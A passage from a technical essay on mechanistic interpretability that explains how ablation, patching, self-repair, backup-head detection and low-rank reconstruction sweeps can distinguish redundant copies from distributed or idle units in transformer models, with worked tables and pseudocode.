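Additive effects do not show that the units have different functions. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that help it answer two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing all 12 reduced the correct answer's margin over the other option by 27 percent. The effect of zeroing any combination of the neurons was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, and no pair interacted by more than the paper's threshold.

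A margin changes roughly in proportion to a small change in the stream, not to its square. So twelve copies that each supply a twelfth of a signal would also have effects that add up. The difference between A and B appears in the loss because the loss is curved, but it can disappear in a nearly linear measure. In Yavuz's case, the group of neurons was supplying something close to a constant. Their activations hardly changed from one question to the next, and replacing them with values from other questions about capitals left the answers unchanged.

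#### Self-repair

If later components compensate more fully for one missing unit than for a missing block, the measured effects of removing single units will be too small, and the units will look more like copies than they are. The later section on backups explains how to detect this.

#### Finite precision and noise

Rounding can hide interactions as well as the effect of removing a single unit. In a second study, Yavuz ran models in 16-bit precision and repeated some measurements with a different batch size, which should not affect the result. The largest discrepancies were between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model, and smaller interactions would have gone unnoticed. Even 32-bit precision can represent numbers near 2.94 only in steps of about 0.0000002, which is several times the effect of removing one copy from the 1,536-unit block.

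To tell the two 1,536-unit arrangements apart, a researcher has to reliably detect an effect of 0.000065, but not one as small as 0.00000004. Careful averaging over a large amount of text might achieve that. It has to work for all the units, though, because a small error in the same direction on each one is multiplied by 1,536 in the sum.

#### Not knowing which units take part

The formula for copies depends on how many there are, which is usually unknown. Suppose only ten units in the 100-unit block do anything, and they are copies of a single operator. Each writes a tenth of the signal, and removing one raises the loss by 1.00/10², or 0.01 nats, the same as removing one unit in arrangement B. Someone who selected active units and measured a few of them would get the same reading from ten copies of one operator as from 100 uncorrelated contributions.

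Measuring the effect of removing each unit in the block on its own would help, because those effects would add up to 0.10 instead of 1.00. The median effect would not help, because most units in this block are idle and the median is zero. Researchers often report a median or a few examples, which don't give the sum.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) gives such an example from an earlier model, where a quarter of each feed-forward layer consists of units that compute "A and B" or "A and not B". One readable unit in the first layer separates common function words from content words, and removing it changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. Removing all the "A and B" and "A and not B" units in that layer raised the loss by 2.23 nats. If the 257 active units contributed equally and their effects were uncorrelated, removing any one would raise the loss by about 0.009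 nats, so the smaller measured change suggests redundancy. This is weak evidence by itself, because the units may differ greatly in strength and an increase of 2.23 nats is far too large for the quadratic rule to be reliable.

### What a near-zero result is compatible with

A near-zero effect from removing one unit has at least five possible explanations. The last column shows the effect a researcher could expect from removing the whole block that contains the unit.

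| The unit may be | Why removing it alone does little | Effect of removing its block |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | It adds almost nothing that depends on the input | Harmful only if other units in the block do work |
| A copy | The remaining copies supply most of the signal | Harmful if the block holds most of the copies |
| A piece of a distributed code | It supplies a small part of each operator | Harmful if the block holds most of the pieces |
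| A part with a backup | Another component takes over | Harmful if the backup is also in the block or cannot cover the whole loss |
| A unit whose effects cancel across inputs | It helps on some tokens and hurts on others | The average may hide these effects again |

Cancellation is a normal result of training. At an optimum, the average slope of the loss is near zero because slightly weakening a unit would help on some tokens and hurt on others, and these effects balance. The effects on individual tokens can therefore be much larger than the average. Michel and colleagues dealt with this by taking the absolute value of the slope for every example before averaging to estimate each head's importance, and they found this step crucial. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) also takes absolute values before averaging in a later method for pruning heads.

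A large effect from removing one unit rules out more than a small effect does. Shilov and colleagues also studied a group of neurons that copies a name from earlier in the text. Removing just one of these neurons raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. No other neuron in the group could replace it, at least under the test conditions, so it was not one of several interchangeable copies.

### What removing the block adds

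If removing a block does substantial damage, at least some of its units must contribute to the network's output. Oskin's legible transformer therefore does depend on the units that need both detectors, although removing them one at a time did not reveal this.

Removing a whole block also doesn't show how much of the damage is specific to that block. In Oskin's earlier model, removing the "A and B" and "A and not B" units from every layer raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time add up to about 3.5. Oskin interprets the excess as a sign of redundancy across layers. But removing the same number of random ordinary units from each layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the damage would be expected from losing any set of units that large. Su and colleagues also found that in ordinary models, removing nearby layers together tends to do more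 damage than removing each one separately does in total.

The block result also depends on where the researcher draws the block's boundary. If an operator has 50 equal copies and the block contains 25 of them, removing the block halves the signal and, by the quadratic rule, does a quarter of the damage that removing the whole operator would do. If removing the block does modest damage, the operator may matter little, or much of it may lie outside the block.

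The result does not show how many operators the block contains or which units compute them. Removing a block of 100 units gives one number, which combines 100 single-unit effects with 4,950 pairwise cross terms. Subtracting the single-unit effects gives the total of the cross terms but does not show which pairs contribute to it. In arrangement A, 1,200 pairs of copies contribute the whole total and the other 3,750 pairs contribute nothing, while in block C every pair contributes the same small amount.

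## Removing groups of units, and finding backups that start only after a removal

Between one unit and the whole block lie groups of intermediate size, and the easiest way to choose them is at random.

### Random groups of growing size

Suppose a researcher removes *k* of a block's *n* units at random and averages the damage over many draws. In the quadratic model, if the units are copies of one operator, this takes away *k*/*n* of the signal and does (*k*/*n*)² as much damage as removing the whole block. If the units' contributions are uncorrelated, the damage from each unit adds up, so the average is *k*/*n* of the damage from removing the whole block.

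Counting pairs gives the curve for everything in between. A random group contains on average *k*/*n* of the single costs and *k*(*k* − 1)/(*n*(*n* − 1)) of the cross terms. If *S* is the sum of the single costs divided by the cost of the block, then

average cost of *k* units ÷ cost of the block = *S*·*k*/*n* + (1 − *S*)·*k*(*k* − 1)/(*n*(*n* − 1))

The table applies this to the blocks of 100 units from the previous section. Block A holds 25 copies of each of four operators, block B holds 100 uncorrelated contributions, and every unit in block C carries a weak trace of one shared signal. The effects of removal are in nats.

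| Units removed | 100 copies of one operator | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In this model *S* determines the whole curve, so the curve adds nothing to exact measurements of the single units and the block. Its advantage is that the effects are large enough to measure. Removing the whole block of 1,536 units raises the loss by 0.1 nats, and removing a random half raises it by 0.025 nats if the units are copies of one operator and 0.05 if they are uncorrelated. That difference is hundreds of times larger than the difference when only one unit is removed. The curve also separates B from a block of ten copies among 90 idle units, where removing one active unit has the same effect as removing one unit of B. Removing a random half raises the loss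 by 0.27 nats in that block and 0.50 in B.

A and C remain indistinguishable unless the researcher chooses groups deliberately. In A, removing all 25 copies of one operator raises the loss by 0.25 nats, while removing 25 random units raises it by only 0.07. In C, removing any group of 25 raises it by 0.07. A random draw will almost never include all the copies of one operator, so the researcher needs a prior guess about which units belong together, for instance from how strongly their activations correlate.

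The curve can also rise above the straight line. In the eight-unit distributed code for clause openers, the units partly cancel, so the damage from removing each unit alone adds up to twice the damage from removing all eight together. Removing four of the units at random does 0.79 times as much damage as removing all eight, on average, compared with 0.50 for uncorrelated units and 0.25 for copies.

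Several things blur the curve in a real network:

- A model that is already badly damaged cannot get much worse, so the curve flattens towards the top and copies look more like uncorrelated units.
- Units with uncorrelated signals may still write constant vectors that point the same way. Writing zeros removes those constants too, which creates positive cross terms and makes the units look like copies. Writing means avoids this.
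- When any one of several units is enough for a decision, as is nearly true of the six vowel neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the damage stays near zero until the last of them goes.

Counting changed predictions misses most of how the effect of removal grows with group size. Oskin removed up to 128 components at the position being predicted. Removing random groups of any size changed at most 5 percent of predictions, while removing the 128 components that contributed most changed nearly all predictions. The random groups were drawn from the whole model, so most of their components had little to do with the prediction.

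The method of ranking components also matters. Oskin divided the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all the other logits. For groups of 64 components, the ratio was 5.5 when the ranking used signed contributions, 3.2 when it ignored the sign and 2.7 when it used the size of the activation. A ranking that ignores the sign also selects components that lower the token's logit, and removing those can raise it.

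### Keeping a few units and removing the rest

The reverse experiment removes everything except one component. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran both versions on a small attention-only transformer. An induction head finds an earlier match to the current token and copies what came after it. In their task, the input is two images, each followed by a label, and then a third image of the same class as one of the first two. The model has to output the matching label. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model cannot memorise them. Guessing between the two labels shown gives 50 percent accuracy, and the trained model reached 99.99 percent.

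In the network Singh and colleagues studied, all the heads in the second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads. Removing any one of them made almost no difference, except that removing the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by about 1 percent. The researchers then switched off every head in that layer but one. Head 3 alone reached about 98 percent accuracy, roughly the same as all the other heads together. Some of the others also did well alone, and heads that attended more strongly to the correct label were more accurate. Singh and colleagues conclude that relying only on removal tests can lead researchers to dismiss heads that do perform the function.

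They also trained the network from scratch with only one second-layer head active. Each head could learn the task alone, though more slowly than the full set. The spare heads may therefore exist because they speed up training, even if the finished network hardly needs them.

This test is easy to pass when measured by accuracy, because a head only has to score the right label above one plausible alternative. It is harder to pass when measured by loss. If a researcher keeps one of 100 perfect copies at its original strength, 99 percent of the signal is still missing, and the damage is 0.98 of what removing the whole block does. Keeping one of 100 uncorrelated units gives 0.99, so perfect copies would fail the test almost as badly as unrelated units.

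By definition, a copy must be able to replace the rest once it is rescaled, which suggests a remedy. The next table shows how much of the damage from removing the block in the quadratic model a researcher can prevent by keeping a few randomly chosen units and multiplying each one's output by the best fixed factor.

| Units kept | 100 copies of one operator | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 1% |
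| 4 | 100% | 69% | 58% | 4% |
| 10 | 100% | 95% | 78% | 10% |

This separates A from C. A recovers completely when one unit is kept from each of its four operators, whereas C recovers at most 58 percent with any four units. The 69 percent for A is an average over random draws, many of which miss an operator. The researcher has to fit the factors on one sample of text and measure the loss on another, because with enough kept units the factors can overfit the first sample.

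Keeping a few components across several layers is also difficult because a late component may depend on an early one that was removed. Oskin kept the eight components that contributed most to a prediction and zeroed the rest at that position. The prediction survived in only 7 percent of cases, although a search could find other sets of about that size that worked. The search looked for kept components that had lost their inputs, restored the components that supplied them, and then removed any components the set didn't need. Units in a single layer do not supply inputs to one another, so a keep-few test within a block avoids this problem.

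### Random subsets and linear predictability

Researchers had already used a looser form of the keep-few test on image networks. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Vedant Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) took random subsets of the units in a layer and trained a linear probe on each. A linear probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations. In one test, the probes sorted small pictures into ten classes using the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. A probe trained on a random 20 percent of that layer's units came within 5 percent of the accuracy of one trained on the whole layer.

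The probe can give each unit a new weight, much as the rescaling above does. A random subset would therefore do well in A, where it contains copies of most operators, and fairly well in C, where averaging many weak traces brings out the shared signal. The result shows that the information is spread widely enough to survive the loss of most units, which is consistent with both arrangements. It also depends on a new readout that the original network doesn't have.

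*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two easily confused properties. A unit is prunable if removing it does not change the network's output much, and redundant if its activation is a linear combination of other units' activations. Both kinds of unit became more common as the researchers widened their networks.

The eight-unit distributed code shows why neither property identifies a copy. Unit 8 fires only on *ran*. On all four tokens, its activation equals unit 2's minus unit 1's plus unit 7's, so it is redundant in this sense. Yet no other unit has its pattern, and removing it has an eighth of the effect of removing the whole block. An idle unit is prunable whether or not other units can predict it. The number of other units needed to predict a unit well helps identify copies, because a copy can be predicted from just one.

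### Identical parts and different parts with the same output

Biologists distinguish redundancy from degeneracy. *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (Edelman and Gally, 2001) defines degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function, and redundancy as the same ability in identical elements. The genetic code is a standard example of degeneracy, since different triplets of DNA letters specify the same amino acid. Degenerate elements may also perform different functions in other conditions. *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, 1999) gives a separate mathematical measure for each property.

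Two units can match on every passage in the test text and still have different read vectors. This matters for ablation because units that count as copies on that text may behave differently on other text. An easy check is to test a suspected pair on a second kind of text, such as computer code if the first was news articles.

Oskin's sufficient sets look more like degeneracy than redundancy. The search for a small set that reproduces a prediction can start from the components whose removal changes the prediction or from a random set of the same size. It succeeded from 89 percent of the first starts and 85 percent of the random ones, and the sets it found had the same median size. Where both searches succeeded, the two sets had an average overlap of 0.31, measured as shared components divided by all distinct components in the pair. Random sets of those sizes would overlap by 0.0004. About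 half the pairs shared at least half their members, and a fifth, as already mentioned, shared none.

Two sets with no members in common can each produce the same token, even if no member of one is a copy of anything in the other. The duplication is therefore between whole sets, and a test that compares units in pairs would miss it. A typical set spans about five layers and includes both units and attention channels. The sets also depend on their context. When Oskin kept one at a position in a different passage, it produced its original token only 7 percent of the time.

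### Self-repair

Everything so far assumes that the surviving components behave roughly as they did before the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that they often don't. It compares a layer's direct effect on the predicted token's logit, measured while later layers are frozen, to its total effect, measured after those layers recompute.

One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer destroys its direct contribution and may also break later layers that rely on it. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, most layers showed the opposite. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ran 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, through four steps:

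1. Run the intact model and record every layer's direct effect on the predicted token.
2. Replace the output of one attention layer with its output on another prompt, and repeat this with 15 different prompts.
3. Let the later layers recompute, and record all the direct effects again.
4. Add up the changes in the later layers. This sum is the compensation.

In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. At middle layers, the compensation restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training and so rewards having spares.

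Some of the compensation came from feed-forward layers and involved no takeover. Many late feed-forward layers lower the logit of the token that the attention layers promote, so when the promotion stops, much of the lowering stops too. McGrath and colleagues separate the two mechanisms with a toy model in which an early component adds 1 to a logit.

| Later component | Early part | Later part | Total | Total after removing the early part |
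|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: subtracts whatever the early part adds | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup: adds 1 only if the early part is missing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the early part changes neither total. In the second row, the function survives in another place, so it has a duplicate. In the first row, the logit never received a net signal, and nothing replaces the early part. In real networks, erasure is partial. If the later component cancels 70 percent of the early one, removing the early one changes the total by only 30 percent of its direct effect, and a researcher could wrongly attribute the other 70 percent to a backup.

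Rushing and Nanda extended the measurement to single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. It varied greatly from token to token, from almost none to more than the head's original effect, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

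The researchers traced part of this compensation to rescaling by the final normalisation. On the tokens where a head mattered most, the rescaling made up for roughly 30 percent of the head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Another part came from a few erasing neurons. In Llama-7B, the most active of these made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. The neurons involved changed with the prompt. When the researchers removed one head of Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16 percent of the tokens they examined.

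*GIM* (2025) identifies another source inside the attention heads. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so if two earlier words supply the same information and an experimenter blocks attention to one, the other receives more weight and the head's output barely changes.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest that true backups might exist because each layer corrects errors that remain in the stream's draft of the answer. If an early head fails to do a job, the signal that the job is needed stays in the stream, and a later head with the same ability responds to it. When they fed some backup heads the input that the usual heads receive, the backup heads began to do the same work, which supports this explanation. However, they note that induction heads do not seem to be repaired in this way.

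#### How repair distorts the comparison

In Oskin's baseline, the predicted drop in the target logit is the sum of the removed contributions. The actual drop was 42 percent of the prediction when four components were removed, 50 percent for 16 and 47 percent for 64. Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, although the final normalisation probably accounts for some of it, since these are raw logits.

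A shortfall that stays near one half for removals of every size does little harm when telling copies from uncorrelated units, because it scales the whole curve evenly. Repair that works better for small removals than for large ones changes the curve's shape. Suppose later layers make up for 80 percent of the loss from removing any one unit in block B, but only 20 percent of the loss from removing the whole block. The measured losses from single removals then add up to 0.20, and the measured loss from removing the block is 0.80. The ratio of the first to the second falls from 1 to 0.25, so the units appear to overlap heavily when they do not overlap at all.

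Running each ablation with and without freezing the later layers shows how much those layers changed the result, but not which component was responsible or whether it is a backup.

### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, proves that no score based only on a component's own activation, slope and removal effect in the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The paper's method therefore removes each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after a chosen primary set has already gone, and asks how much the effect grows:

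score(*u*) = *E*(*z*ₛ − *z*ₛ₊ᵤ) − *E*(*z*₀ − *z*ᵤ)

Here *z*₀ is the intact model's list of logits, and the other subscripts show whether the researcher removed the candidate *u*, the primary set *s*, or both. *E* measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its probability in the intact model, computed at each token and averaged over the test text. A shift common to all the logits has no variance, so it does not affect *E*.

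Suppose the model chooses between two words and gives the right word a logit 2 higher than the other, so that word has a probability of 0.88. The table compares three candidates.

| Candidate | Loss of margin, intact model | Loss of margin, primary set already removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of eight copies that share the work | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

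For the last row, the primary set consists of some of the other copies. Their contributions add, so each copy supplies 0.25 whether or not the others are present. The method therefore detects backups but not copies that were already working, at least where later layers respond in proportion to their input. This helps interpret a near-zero result from a single removal, because a backup and a working copy both reduce the damage, but only the backup changes its behaviour after the removal.

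The growth combines the interactions between the candidate and every subset of the primary set, including those among three or more components. Measuring each interaction separately would take exponentially more runs as the primary set gets larger. Conditional co-ablation needs two runs per candidate and two more for reference. Scoring all the heads took about six seconds in GPT-2 small and six minutes in Llama-3.1-8B.

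#### The test on GPT-2 small

The main test uses the same kind of sentence as the earlier example about Mary, John and the apple. Previous work had identified three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output, and eight backups. Removing the three heads only lowers the margin between the names from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

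The task was to pick out the eight backups among the 141 heads left after setting aside the three. The score below is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect after the primary heads are gone | 0.758 |
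| Slope of the output after the primary heads are gone | 0.767 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the performance comes from comparing the two states, since replacing *E* with an ordinary squared distance still gives 0.905. A measure that uses the known right and wrong names reaches 0.971, but using it requires knowing in advance what the heads are supposed to do.

The researchers ran two controls to test whether any disturbance would activate the same heads. For the first, they searched 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary three in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. Removing those trios instead lowered the score to 0.40. For the second, they held the normalisation factors at their intact values. The score rose to 0.983, so the rescaling described above was not the source of the signal.

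A third experiment tested whether the selected heads contribute to the repair. After removing the primary three, the researchers froze the top eight candidates at their intact outputs so they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight known backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. Therefore, either the selected set includes heads that matter for the repair but are not among the known backups, or freezing it also disrupts the task in other ways.

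One rival method, ranking heads by how often they are active together with the primary heads, came close, scoring 0.93 without removing anything. This does not contradict the proof, which concerns information about one component at a time. But removing the heads chosen by that ranking reproduced the effect of removing the known backups much less well.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 further cases, the researchers measured repair directly by freezing each candidate, then compared the result with the candidate's score. The rank correlation was positive in 11 cases but averaged only 0.12. In each of eight other models, adding the selected heads to an account of induction worked better than adding random heads, but in three of them the next-strongest induction heads worked at least as well. The method also requires the researcher to supply the primary set, and nearly all the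 tests used heads. Applying it to a block of 1,536 units would take about 3,000 runs over the test text, which is feasible for a small model.

### When patching and ablation disagree without any repair

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that a component can seem essential in one experiment and dispensable in another even when nothing in the network compensates for its loss. Such a mismatch is a natural reason to suspect a backup, but it doesn't prove there is one. The theorem compares ablation with activation patching, which replaces a component's contribution with the one it makes on another input.

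In Khemais's model, each component is a carrier: it adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by a number α that depends on the input. A score, linear in the stream, decides between two answers by its sign. Let β be the effect of the carrier's vector on the score. The experimenter runs the model on a receiver input *B* and patches in values from a donor input *A*. Then

change from patching the carrier = β·(α(*A*) − α(*B*))

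change from ablating the carrier = −β·α(*B*)

Patching thus measures the carrier's contrast between the two inputs, and ablation measures its level on one of them. Neither number limits the other.

Khemais constructs a case in which patching any one carrier flips the decision but ablating any one does not. With four carriers, let β be 1 for each, α(*A*) = 1 and α(*B*) = −½, and let the rest of the network add 1 to the score on both inputs. The intact score is 4 + 1 = 5 on *A* and −2 + 1 = −1 on *B*, so the model gives opposite answers.

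| Change made on input *B* | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | original |
| Patch one carrier from *A* | +0.5 | flipped |
| Ablate one carrier | −0.5 | original |
| Ablate three carriers | +0.5 | flipped |

Patching a carrier replaces −½ with 1, a change of 1.5, which is more than the margin of 1. Ablating it replaces −½ with 0, a change of only 0.5. The other three carriers do what they did before. No component takes over after the ablation, though someone who had seen only the first three rows might look for one.

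Khemais describes this as redundancy. All four carriers have the same values in the example, but two inputs are too few to show that they are copies. The table would look the same if the carriers differed on a third input, or if they wrote in four different directions that happened to affect the score equally.

Under the same formulas, ablation can also flip a decision that patching leaves unchanged. If a carrier has α = −1.5 on both inputs and the score on *B* is again −1, patching the carrier changes nothing, but ablating it raises the score to +0.5 and flips the decision. This happens because setting the carrier to zero removes its constant contribution, while patching in its value from another input keeps it.

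The formulas are exact only if the contributions add and the rest of the network stays fixed. Removing a head, for example, changes the input to the feed-forward part of its layer. Khemais measured such interactions across 39 ablations in small trained transformers and found that the additive model predicted the results less well as the interactions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

A disagreement between patching and ablation is therefore weak evidence for a backup. The evidence is stronger if another component changes after the removal and preventing that change causes further damage, which is what the freezing experiment on GPT-2 small measured.

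## Adding back a low-rank reconstruction of what the block wrote

In the keep-few test, four random units from arrangement A miss at least one of its four operators nine times out of ten. A rank sweep avoids this problem because it keeps directions in the residual stream instead of units. Oskin removes one layer's block, adds back an approximation of its contribution built from only *r* directions, and measures how much of the lost performance returns as *r* grows. A block that computes a few operators many times should need only a few directions.

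### The procedure

The experimenter runs the intact model on a sample of text and records the block's contribution at every token in a matrix *C*, with one row per token. The next step is to subtract the mean row *m* from every row and compute the singular value decomposition of the result. This gives a set of directions, ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, and the first *r* of them are the rows of the basis matrix *Q*.

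Then run the model on different text. At the block's layer, compute the block's contribution *c* as usual, but write this vector to the stream in its place:

*ĉ* = *m* + (*c* − *m*)·*Q*ᵀ·*Q*

Multiplying by *Q*ᵀ gives *r* numbers, one per direction, and multiplying by *Q* turns them back into a vector in the stream. Whatever else *c* contained is gone. The later layers recompute from the altered stream, and the restored fraction compares the resulting loss with two others:

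restored fraction = (loss with block removed − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss with block removed − intact loss)

Suppose the intact loss is 2.94 nats and removing the block raises it to 3.04. If adding back a reconstruction lowers the loss to 2.96, the restored fraction is 0.08/0.10, or 80 percent. The causal rank is the smallest rank *r* at which the reconstruction reaches a stated restored fraction, such as 95 percent.

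```
# Fit the directions on one sample of text
C = block's contributions on fit_text      # tokens x d
m = mean row of C
V = right singular vectors of (C - m)      # as rows, largest first

# Measure the loss on other text
def run(r):
    Q = first r rows of V
    at every token, replace the block's contribution c
        with m + (c - m) Qᵀ Q, and let later layers recompute
    return average loss on test_text

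L_intact  = loss of the untouched model on test_text
L_removed = run(0)                         # only the mean remains
for r in 1, 2, 3, ..., d:
    restored[r] = (L_removed - run(r)) / (L_removed - L_intact)

causal_rank = smallest r with restored[r] >= 0.95
```

When *r* equals the full width *d*, the reconstruction is complete, so `run(d)` has to match the intact loss apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the code has a bug. At intermediate ranks, the restored fraction can fall below zero, because a partial signal may disrupt later layers more than a constant does. It can also exceed 1 if the missing part was increasing the loss. To save time, a researcher can test ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then fill in the ranks around the point where the curve crosses 95 percent. The code also doesn't need to store *C*, which may have millions of rows. It can instead add up the *d*-by-*d* matrix (*C*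 − *m*)ᵀ(*C* − *m*) token by token, since the eigenvectors of that matrix give the same directions.

The later layers have to recompute here, because freezing them would capture only a direction's direct effect on the logits and miss operators whose signal a later layer uses.

### Why copies give a low rank

If *n* units have the same activation *a*(*t*), their joint contribution is

*a*(*t*)·*c*₁ + *a*(*t*)·*c*₂ + … + *a*(*t*)·*c*ₙ = *a*(*t*)·(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

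The sum in brackets is one fixed vector, so the contribution has rank 1 even if the write vectors all differ. For example, a unit that writes (3, 0) and a copy that writes (0, 4) together write (3, 4) multiplied by their shared activation. The rank is also 1 if one activation is a multiple of the other. If the activations also differ by a constant, the constant adds the same vector at every token, and subtracting the mean removes it. The output of a block that computes *k* operators therefore has rank at most *k*, however many copies of each operator the block contains.

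The quadratic model gives the whole curve for arrangements A and B. A rank-*r* reconstruction leaves out every piece after the first *r*, and the damage is proportional to their squared size, so

restored fraction at rank *r* = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) ÷ (sum of all the σ²)

If the four operators in A write along orthogonal directions, the matrix for A has four equal singular values. Under the same assumption, the matrix for B has 100.

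| Rank of the reconstruction | A restored | B restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 75% | 3% |
| 4 | 100% | 4% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 100% | 50% |
| 95 | 100% | 95% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

The causal rank at the 95 percent level is 4 for A and 95 for B. At rank 4, the two reconstructions are 0.96 nats apart, which is large enough to measure. Block C has rank 1 because its units carry weak traces of one signal, although none of them is a copy. A low rank therefore needs further checks before it can be taken as a sign of redundant copies.

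### The constant part and the loudest tokens

Several settings can change the curve, and the first is whether to subtract the mean. Suppose a block adds (10, 0, 0) at every token, while its one operator adds (0, 1, 0) on half of the tokens and (0, −1, 0) on the rest. Without centring, the rank is 2 and the largest direction is the constant, which centring removes to leave a rank of 1. Centring is better for counting operators, since an operator has to depend on the input. Leaving the mean in and starting from zero ablation measures how many directions it takes to replace everything the block supplies. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio as the restored fraction, starting from zero ablation.

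Restored fractions from the two starting points are not comparable, because each is measured against the damage done by its own ablation. Contrary to expectation, replacing a component's output with its mean can do more damage than replacing it with nothing. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports that removing the feed-forward part of the last layer of Mistral 7B raised perplexity by 3.05 when nothing replaced its output and by 4.51 when the mean did.

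Centring does not help with a very large vector that appears at only a few tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that, in ten language models, such vectors put 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance of the middle-layer residual stream along a single direction. Early feed-forward layers write these values, so the first direction in a sweep on an early block could mainly capture them. Leaving out the first token of each text cut that direction's share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Wang and colleagues instead drop any vector whose length is more than five standard deviations from the mean. Excluding such tokens makes the basis describe ordinary text better, but it may leave the reconstruction poor at the tokens where the block writes most. Running the sweep with and without these tokens shows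 how much the result depends on them.

### The text

A basis can overfit its sample. With only 500 tokens, *C* has at most 500 independent rows, so a rank-500 basis would look complete when tested on the same tokens, even for a 768-dimensional block. On new text, the missing directions raise the loss, so the basis needs to be fitted and tested on separate text. Salfati, for example, fits it on 8,192 tokens and measures perplexity on other samples.

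How many tokens are enough depends on the width of the stream, and the way to find out is to repeat the fit. Wang and colleagues did this for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, using five separate samples of 10 million tokens. They compared the results by effective rank. To compute it, divide the singular values by their sum to get shares *p*, then take

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

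Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. The two values of 18 and 9 in the first section's example give 1.89 rather than 2, because one is larger than the other. Across the five samples, the effective rank of the attention output averaged 2,523 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so samples of that size are far larger than a stable estimate needs. For a narrower model, a researcher could fit the reconstruction on two smaller samples and check that the two restored-fraction curves agree.

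The breadth of the text can matter more than the amount. In the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, the effective rank of the residual stream was 3,140 on a broad collection of Chinese text but 2,000 on computer code. The effective rank of the feed-forward output hardly changed, at 3,558 on the Chinese text and 3,495 on code. Narrow text may never trigger some of a block's operators, so a low rank measured on it may reflect the text rather than the block. But on very mixed text, an operator that matters only for code contributes little to the average loss, so the sweep can reach 95 percent without it.

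### Layers, threshold and control

A researcher can also run the sweep on one layer's block or on the blocks of several layers together. Results from one layer are easier to interpret because removing the block doesn't change its input, so the contribution *c* is the same as in the intact model. With several layers, each reconstruction changes the input to the next block. Salfati measured a related effect by replacing whole layers with linear maps fitted to their inputs and outputs. Replacing the last layer of Mistral 7B added 1.71 to the perplexity, but replacing five layers in turn added 151. By then, the maps explained 60 percent of the squared size of a layer's contribution, down from 94 percent.

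Sweeping a single layer may leave little damage to restore. If removing the block adds only 0.01 nats, an error of 0.001 nats in any of the losses shifts the restored fraction by about 10 percentage points, so the point where the curve crosses 95 percent is unreliable. Copies in other layers reduce the damage further because they keep working while the block is gone. Joint removal covers those copies too, but it shifts the inputs.

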